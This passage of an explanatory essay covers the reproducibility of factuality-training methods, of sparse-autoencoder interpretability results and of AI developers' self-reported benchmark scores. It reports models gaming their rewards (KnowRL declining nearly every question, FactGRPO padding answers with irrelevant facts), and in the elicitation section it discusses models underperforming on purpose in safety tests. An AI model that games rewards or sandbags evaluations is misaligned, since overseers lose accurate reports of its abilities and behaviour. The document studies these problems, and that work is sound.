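| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted questions, released model | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% | 500 of the test questions |
| FactGRPO, precision of biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 | A tenth of the training, adapters |
| FAITH, average precision on four data sets | +1.20 | +0.33 | Less training data |

Amatya and colleagues count FLAME's factuality gain as reproduced because their version scored 54.2 on biographies, while the original scored 47.9. But all four models in their FLAME experiment scored higher than the published ones, including those with standard training. FLAME's lead over the full standard procedure was about half the published lead. FLAME gained 0.3 points over standard training on examples alone, compared with the published 3.2.

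FLAME's inventors had also reported that the method did not make the model worse at following instructions. In the reproduction, a judge model chose the standard model's answers over FLAME's in nearly two thirds of comparisons. The researchers who repeated the work could not get the inventors' reward models, so they built their own, and the original judge was no longer available. They trained each version only once, so they could not tell which of these differences lowered FLAME's win rate.

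### A score that rose as correct answers fell

The retest of KnowRL used the model its inventors had released, so the result doesn't depend on retraining. The retest reproduced the published gain, but the inventors had measured accuracy only on the questions the model tried to answer, and the trained model tried to answer very few.

| 500 factual questions | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
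| Attempted | 449 | 35 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers, though it did not learn more facts. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether one mainly wants to avoid false statements or to get questions answered, and the accuracy figure alone does not show that tradeoff.

The reward encourages this behaviour. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, while declining scores 1, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In four of the re-testers' own training runs, the model ended up declining nearly every question. Two of these runs used the learning rate in the released code, which was ten times the one in the paper, and the other two skipped the first training stage. When the re-testers followed the paper on both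 points, the model declined only 0.2% of questions during training.

### Methods that did not get a fair chance

The largest gap in the table, between +24.8 and −2.64 for FactAlign, is weak evidence against the method. Its inventors, Huang and Chen, had mixed their factuality data with general-purpose examples of good and bad answers, which the re-testers left out. When Huang and Chen tried leaving them out, their model scored 61.33, slightly below its starting score of 61.74, and often repeated itself. The re-testers therefore confirmed a result the inventors had already reported. The general-purpose examples came from UltraFeedback, a public collection named in the original paper, so the re-testers could probably have included them.

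FactAlign's released model is a better test. The re-testers compared it with the model it was built from, using the same questions and judge, and found a gain of 2.68 points (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.15). The number of claims per answer hardly changed, but unsupported claims fell by 19%. The inventors had reported a gain of 7.3 points for a model of this type. The re-testers used newly generated questions on which all scores were much lower, so the two gains are not on quite the same scale.

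FactGRPO got the least fair test. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, 11% of the published number, and had two or three high-end chips where the inventors used 40 for this stage. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed, while the inventors had trained the whole model. They kept the inventors' learning rate, although adapters often need a higher one, and the average reward barely rose during training. They had predicted a gain far below the published one, and they write that the run shows what a tenth of the training achieves rather than what the method can do. Their summary still lists FactGRPO among the methods that did not reproduce.

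The shortened stage can't explain the whole difference. In the original paper, biography precision had already risen 10.6 points after the first stage, in which the model learns from example answers. The re-testers used the inventors' released examples for that stage and gained 0.2 points in their common test. They also scored the untrained model about 9 points higher than the inventors had, so part of the published gain may come from a low starting score. The two teams used different numbers of biographies, and the available results don't show how much each difference contributed.

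The reproduction of FAITH used about a tenth of the available prompts in its last training stage and omitted the final step, a program that looks up evidence and corrects the answer. To allow for the missing step, the re-testers fairly compared their result with the inventors' figure for FAITH without it. The two gains, 1.20 and 0.33, are both small, and the difference could be due to chance in a single training run. The inventors had reported about 10 points for the full system, which nobody has yet retested.

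Amatya and Setty work at a university and at Factiverse, a fact-checking company that might benefit if people believed that training alone cannot make models truthful. But they published their code, data and trained models, contacted the inventors of all five methods, and listed every departure from the original papers, so readers can tell which of their tests were weak.

### Five methods on one model

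For the common comparison, the re-testers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with each method. They tested the trained models on two sets of short questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of requests for long answers. The table gives results for one set of each kind. The last column counts only claims that address the request.

| Model | Correct on TruthfulQA | Claims per biography | Precision of biographies | F1@20, relevant claims only |
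|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

Only two gains over the untrained model were significant. FAITH had higher precision on biographies when only relevant claims counted, but it typically answered in about three words, with less than one claim per biography. FactGRPO's F1@20 for relevant claims was 0.017 higher, but this gain was not significant when the re-testers set K to 23 instead of 20.

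The result also depends on where the program looks for evidence. When the re-testers checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for all the models that give long answers, a larger effect than the choice of method had. FactGRPO also became significantly more precise than the untrained model.

This comparison is a fair test of low-compute versions of the five methods. The re-testers used adapters, trained each method once with its published hyperparameters, and needed only about 140 hours of chip time in total. FLAME's main idea is to train a model on its own answers, but here the model learned from answers written by people and by Llama-2, an older and larger model. Proper training should also raise a model's score on the reward used to train it. However, the FLAME model scored slightly lower than the untrained model on FLAME's reward, and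 the KnowRL model scored about the same as the untrained model on KnowRL's. The training seems to have been ineffective in these two cases, so the comparison can't show whether the rewards would work with more training. Still, a team with one or two chips has good reason not to expect the published gains.

### How length and brevity passed for factuality

F1@100 can rise steeply without an improvement in accuracy. As a made-up example, suppose a model makes 65 claims per answer and 50 are supported. Its precision is 77% and its F1@100 is 0.61. If it learns to write answers twice as long, with 100 supported claims out of 130, its precision stays at 77% but its F1@100 rises to 0.87.

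FactAlign's published gain on its main model looks similar. Claims per answer rose from 66.8 to 135.1, precision from 77.4% to 79.6%, and F1@100 from 61.7 to 86.5. Huang and Chen acknowledged that the gain came mainly from longer answers, and their test prompts asked for as much detail as possible. Readers who want detail get more of it at about the same accuracy, but by these figures they also get about 28 unsupported claims per answer instead of about 15.

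By contrast, FAITH trains on short answers to quiz questions, and after the first stage the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. Short answers contain few mistakes, so they score well on a measure based on precision even if they leave out nearly everything the user asked for.

FactGRPO's reward allows a third shortcut, because a true claim earns credit even if it is irrelevant to the question. In one of the re-testers' runs, which lacked the part of the reward that checks relevance, the model said it knew nothing about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality.

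Chen and colleagues had found this problem themselves and added the relevance bonus to fix it. When they rewarded only precision, precision rose by 24.7 points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for detail raised precision further and lowered the win rate to 36.9%. With the relevance bonus and no reward for detail, precision rose by 23.1 points and the win rate was 54.4%. They also used a stronger judge for the final test than for training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned one judge's preferences.

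Amatya and colleagues argue that models exploit FactGRPO's reward by adding irrelevant facts, but their evidence is mixed. They found such facts in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that write long answers. On a second set of requests, though, removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision more than any other method's. The model that labelled claims as irrelevant also made many mistakes. Where two human checkers agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

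*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports safety and helpfulness separately, which makes trade-offs between them visible. It scores each trained model with an evaluator that was not used in that model's training.

### Interpretability tools against simple baselines

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model, partly to help detect or prevent unsafe behaviour. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few features chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept a person would recognise. The SAE learns without labelled examples, so people or language models must then work out what each feature means.

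A user could then detect a concept by checking whether its feature is active, or steer the model towards it by strengthening the feature. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other techniques on both tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four positions inside two of Google's Gemma models. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines three ratings: whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so the score also reflects whether steering makes the answer less useful. The detection score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

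| Technique | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, or asking a model whether it is present | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Further training with an adapter (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
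| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activations for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. A linear probe learns a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. Both methods are far simpler than an SAE and detected concepts better. The detection task was fairly easy, though, since counting words did almost as well.

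Wu and colleagues included their own method in the comparison, but it steered less well than prompting, and SAEs would have done badly even if their method had been left out. They partly blamed the SAEs' poor results on the feature labels, which a language model had written. The detection scores support this explanation. When the team used labelled examples to pick a better feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, although steering did not improve.

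Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up the idea that the labels were at fault. They matched features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange give their posts, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA but still below prompting. They also tested 100 random features with the old labels and got scores much like AxBench's, so their study reproduces the original finding as well as limiting it.

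The match with LoRA is less certain because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of rerunning LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than with the old ones, which suggests that their concepts were easier and that LoRA might have improved too. They write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for each concept, so better labels are a more likely reason for the improvement than better tuning.

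### Researchers who reported against their own programme

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had strong reasons to want sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to succeed. The team's two main goals in an earlier progress update both involved SAEs, and some of its members had invented an improved version, described in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues). In 2025 the team reported that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes on a task it cared about.

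The task was to recognise requests with harmful intent, including requests from sources and in disguises absent from the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected a detector based on a few meaningful SAE features to work better on unfamiliar requests than a linear probe, which uses all the activations. The linear probes were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data, and about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team then trained its SAEs further on conversations, in case the original training data had put them at a disadvantage, but this closed only about half the gap.

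The comparison slightly favoured the probes, because the team had used SAEs to find and remove accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. Without this step, the probes might have learned to rely on the formatting. Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs useful for exploring data, but gave basic research on them a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found several tasks on which SAEs seemed to help at first, then got similar results with simpler methods. The team wrote in a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that "we really wanted SAEs to win" and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Researchers who stopped at the first good result would have published those improvements. This study is not fully independent of the DeepMind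 report, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test what SAEs are for. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give a better detector than a probe trained directly on labelled examples. He suggested that SAEs could be most useful where nobody has such examples, for instance in removing a model's reliance on a person's gender without data that isolates gender. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had changed its priorities because of several failures combined, and that such a large gap still suggested SAEs had missed an important concept.

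Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the decomposition directly on artificial data whose true features they knew. SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. This partly answers Marks's objection, though features in a real model may be easier or harder to recover.

### What held up in other hands

Linear probes have the best record of the techniques compared here. The AxBench and DeepMind teams did not invent probes, and each had worked on a rival technique, yet both found that probes detected their target at least as well as the more elaborate methods. Probes also need little enough compute to run while a model is in use, and Smith and colleagues suggested them for monitoring unsafe behaviour.

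That success does not extend to every target. Many researchers have tried to use a model's activations to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) argues that a detector is hard to design without a rigorous definition of hallucination, and advises testing on a different data set from the one used for training. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared 22 detection methods, including one developed by its own authors. On some data sets, methods scored between 0.85 and 1.00, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, because they could pick up accidental differences in wording. Their scores fell to nearly 0.5 once the researchers removed those differences. On a benchmark called RAGTruth, all 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

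In tests on a Llama model, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports an average score of 0.671 for a detector that only measures the length of an answer, almost the same as the 0.678 for eRank, a more elaborate method. But perplexity, another simple baseline, scored 0.784, so the better detectors did pick up more than length.

Steering has held up on average but not in every case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which adding a fixed direction to a model's activations shifted many behaviours the intended way overall but had no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. Strong steering also made the text worse in those tests. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three related techniques, including DoLa, which is meant to make answers more factual. Across a wide range of models, the benefits varied greatly by model and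 task.

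## AI developers testing their own models

Amatya and colleagues could retest five factuality methods because they had open models to train. OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers keep their best models on their own computers. They announce each new model with a table of scores, many of which they measured themselves. If inventors put more effort into whatever they want to succeed, a developer's own tests may favour its own model. This inference is only an analogy, like the one with the allegiance effect in psychotherapy. Direct evidence comes from cases where a developer and an outsider tested the same model, or nearly the same one.

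### What carries over from research on methods

A developer testing its own model has most of the freedom that the inventor of a method has. It chooses the prompt, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts and the computing time for each question. It also decides which benchmarks to put in the announcement. Because it knows its own model much better than its rivals' models, it may run theirs with less care.

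A difference in prompts can account for most of a model's lead over a rival. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step in this test, while the rivals listed beside it had not. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so GPT-4o's lead over it falls from 1.9 points to 0.4.

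The analogy is weaker in other respects. A high score can bring a company customers and investors, which is a stronger motive than most academics have, although the company also risks its reputation if customers find the model worse than advertised. Rivals have the same motive, so every large developer tunes its own model and publishes the result, whereas nobody had a commercial reason to tune the LSTM or the triplet loss. A developer that copies a rival's published score may therefore be comparing two carefully run models, provided the test conditions match.

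The biggest difference is that outsiders often can't repeat the test. Musgrave and colleagues could retrain models from scratch with every metric learning loss they compared. Someone who doubts a company's score can usually run only the version of the model on sale, which may differ from the one the company tested, and may not know which prompts and tools the company used. If the two scores differ, an outsider can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model version, the prompts or the tools.

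### Developers' scores and independent scores

Developers' scores and independent scores agree closely on one well-known benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute, ran its own tests of eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. It compared its results with the developers' own scores for seven of the models and, for the eighth, with a third party's score that the developer endorsed. None of the eight scores differed significantly from Epoch's, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

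Comparing one model at a time can detect only a large difference, however. Epoch's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer's figure had to be about 4 to 6 points higher than Epoch's to be statistically significant. Averaging the differences for all seven developers' own figures can detect a smaller gap. Six figures were higher than Epoch's and one was 0.2 points lower, and on average the developers' figures were 1.1 points higher. The standard error of that average is roughly 1 point, so the results are compatible with anything from no inflation to inflation of about 3 points.

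*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a broader comparison from SPAR, an AI safety research fellowship programme, found a larger gap. It matched 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an independent tester had run the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

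The matching was partly automatic, with language models deciding which names in three databases referred to the same model. SPAR's *How We Built This* reports that an audit of the method found 27 problems, including a bias towards versions of models that reason at length and arbitrary rules for flagging outliers. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data for a comparison. The page also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical, although the reported average is 25 times as large. Since the gaps are skewed upwards, a minority of large ones may account for much of the average.

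A 5-point gap also doesn't show which score is wrong. Outside testers can get lower scores than a model is capable of, as many researchers did with BERT4Rec when they stopped training it too early. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reports that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely reasons are its prompts, its limit on how much text a model may process, and the software it puts around the model. Such choices seem to matter less on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of the output for one open model, the score ranged from 74% to 80%, and the test has so few questions that this variation could be chance.

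### Which benchmarks appear in the announcement

A developer's scores can all be correct and still, taken together, make its model look better than it is. CAISI (2026) found an example when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table gives some of CAISI's results.

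| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles, only partly disclosed) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 32% | 46% |

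DeepSeek V4 keeps up on science and mathematics but falls well behind on the benchmarks in the last three rows, which DeepSeek's report did not include. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's figure for GPQA Diamond, so faulty scoring is unlikely to explain the gap. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. The answers to PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also unlikely to have been in a model's training data.

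CAISI has a stake in the results, because it belongs to a government that sees China as a competitor in AI. But anyone can run DeepSeek V4 on the public benchmarks, and CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends.

CAISI found much the same with another Chinese model. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced the company's scores on two benchmarks, but on PortBench the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no scores for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse. CAISI found that the model never refused to help develop software exploits in ten test tasks.

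### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

One much-discussed gap between a developer's score and an outsider's was due more to differences in the model and the set-up than to who ran the test. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which had built FrontierMath, tested the o3 that OpenAI had just released and got about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

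A TechCrunch story reprinted by BusinessGhana gives several explanations. OpenAI obtained its figure with a very large amount of computing per problem, and perhaps with better software around the model. The organisation ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, confirmed that the public o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so the company had not concealed how much the score depended on computing.

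The problems may also have differed. Epoch used a newer set of 290 problems, and OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180, on which a score of 25% means about 45 solved. If the newer set contained all the earlier problems, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the additions would still score 15.5%. In that case, the added problems can't explain the whole fall to 10%, and the change of model or set-up must account for some of it.

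OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI and owns its content, as Crouse notes in *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributors did not know the details of OpenAI's involvement, and that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that involvement. This tie makes the low score more credible, since Epoch had more reason to please OpenAI than to embarrass it.

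The case does not amount to a failed reproduction, because Epoch could not test the model that OpenAI had tested. For a customer, though, 10% was the more useful number. (AI has since improved enormously on these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, reports 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.)

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Independent evaluation doesn't remove the problem if developers can choose which results the public sees. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rank models, and companies often cite the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analysed a sample of these contests and found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model at once without having to publish the results or identify the versions later.

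Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for images. The start-up Reka tested one, Cohere tested four, and university laboratories tested none. Several researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but the argument rests on counts that others with the same data could check.

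If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, the highest-scoring one will score about two standard deviations above its true level. If each rating is typically off by 10 points (a made-up figure), a company that publishes only that version will gain about 20 points by luck.

A company may have a good reason to test many versions, since it wants to release the one people like best. If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. The site could remove the part due to luck by rating the released model only on votes cast after the private trial. Publishing the number of versions each company tried would also help.

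### One model with two test set-ups

The effect of a developer's knowledge of its own model is easiest to see in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games. The player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and scores higher for using fewer moves. The software around a model, called a harness, determines what the model sees and remembers from one move to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used the same plain harness for every company's models.

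OpenAI measured how much the harness mattered. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports turning on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of dropping it. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

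ARC Prize later tested OpenAI's next model both ways and reported the results for six levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By then, the standard harness let a model carry forward any notes it selected.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
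| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI announced the 99.9% score. Picking the best of six runs raised it only slightly, because the six scores in the right-hand column are close together. Changing the harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, and made the runs cheaper.

In November 2026 the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also stresses that the perfect score required a special set-up.

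There is a reasonable case for each harness. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with the two settings turned on, so the adapted harness shows what a customer's model can do. ARC Prize wants to compare models under the same conditions, and thinks a truly general AI should manage with a plain harness. But the optimizer studies found that identical conditions can still favor one method over another. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an outdated interface, without features that were already available for Claude.

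Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely shared comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. With the standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points instead of 92. The improvement is still very large, but two fifths of the apparent gain came from the harness.

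The same mistake can occur in a comparison with a rival. Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16% with the standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building harnesses, reports 99.95% for the same model with its own harness.

| | Standard harness | Tailored harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% |

Astra's tailored score is 70 points higher than Opus 5's standard score. When both models use standard harnesses, the lead is 32.5 points. When both use tailored ones, it disappears, though the two scores are too close to 100% to show which model is better. Opus 5's tailored score calls for some caution because Strands Agents was promoting its own product, and its harness may give more help than OpenAI's settings do. It may also have used the public games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than in the official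 test.

### When too little effort makes a model look safer

Developers also test whether their models have dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Elicitation means prompting a model, giving it tools or training it further so that a test shows what it can do. Extra elicitation makes a developer's own model look better when it is compared with rivals, but too little makes the model look safer than it is when the test is for dangerous abilities.

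Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards to any model that scores above 25% on a test of some dangerous ability. If the set-up mattered as much as it did in OpenAI's experiment, the model would score 13.3% with a plain harness and 38.3% with two more settings turned on. The developer would add the safeguards only in the second case. OpenAI's experiment used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles, so the effect may be quite different in size in a test of hacking or biology.

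Developers also have different incentives in safety tests. A developer wants a high score in a contest, but a high score for a dangerous ability can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release. If people work hardest for the results they want, developers will put more effort into eliciting their own models' abilities than their rivals' in contests, and too little into eliciting dangerous abilities in safety tests. The comparisons of developers' and outsiders' scores are evidence only about the first part of this prediction, because they concern ordinary benchmarks on which every developer wants to do well.

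Safeguards can also hide an ability, since a model that refuses a task gets no points for it. CAISI therefore tested the hacking skills of several American models using non-public versions with some safeguards switched off. A model might also do badly on purpose. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, looked for this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of the model's reasoning helped establish that it probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

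A high score with a tailored harness is good evidence that a model has an ability, whoever ran the test, but a low score is good evidence that it lacks the ability only if the testers tried hard to bring it out. An outside tester with a plain harness can therefore usefully check a developer's advertised claims, but may be worse than the developer at finding dangerous abilities.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

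In 2026 METR examined how much AI speeds up the development of new models at Anthropic, which no single benchmark can measure. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare for dangerous abilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

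METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

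When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would overstate the speed-up, just as a starting score that is too low overstates a gain from reinforcement learning. Anthropic may also tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Anthropic had published its own view in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR judged that the report understated how much AI sped up the research, and thought it plausible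 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The two sets of figures are closer than they seem, because they measure different things at different times. METR compared the speed of progress with that of an earlier period, while Anthropic compared it with what the present speed would be without AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, its speed without that contribution would be 1.2 times the earlier speed. AI would then make the work about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than the doubling that Anthropic denied, although the true factor would be higher if AI was already helping before October 2025.

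METR and Anthropic therefore judged uncertain evidence differently. METR saw a private version of the risk report and other internal data, and it found that much of the evidence allowed more than one interpretation. The disagreement did not come from repeating an experiment and getting a different result. Its direction fits the idea that developers are slower to reach findings that would oblige them to act, but this is a single case. METR may lean the other way, because its purpose is to inform the public about AI risks.

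In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the company's previous report, from February, because it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the survey framed them poorly. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Readers can assess this criticism without secret data because it concerns the method.

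Readers can't do the same for the later assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, that evidence could help other developers to speed up. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could not discuss. The public can therefore read METR's opinion of Anthropic's research but lacks the evidence to form its own.

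### Practices for developers

A fairer test could follow the equal-budget rules from research on methods, and outside testers have already tried most parts of such a test.

| Practice | Who has tried it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give rivals' models as good a set-up as one's own, or also report everyone's score on a standard one | ARC Prize now reports and labels both kinds of score | A standard set-up can suit some models better than others |
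| State the budget for each model | CAISI gives its limits on the text processed, and ARC Prize gives the cost of each run | The budget leaves out the work of designing the set-up |
| Fix the benchmarks and settings before seeing results | CAISI committed itself to its benchmarks in advance | Whoever draws up the list can still favour someone |
| Let outsiders run or examine the tests with enough access | METR has piloted risk assessments with five companies | The developer decides what outsiders see and publish |

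Tests for dangerous abilities need a different rule about effort because they don't compare the model with a rival. The developer should try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as it does to get the scores it advertises. If a launch announcement quotes results from a tailored harness, the safety tests should use one that is at least as good. Readers could check this if developers described the harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget for both sets of tests.

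Developers have good reasons to do much of this testing themselves. They know their models best, and the two settings that tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol came from OpenAI, not from ARC Prize. They also need to protect unreleased models and research that competitors could copy. Outside testing may also be too slow, since METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about two months. Speed is less of a problem for ordinary benchmarks. ARC Prize published its scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the launch.

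None of these reasons requires the developer to run every test alone. The developer can give an outsider its recommended settings and let the outsider choose the questions. A partial example is CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, which used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt. A developer can also answer written questions about facts that outsiders cannot observe, as OpenAI did for METR before the release of GPT-5. METR reported that the answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading, though it still had to trust that OpenAI's answers were true.
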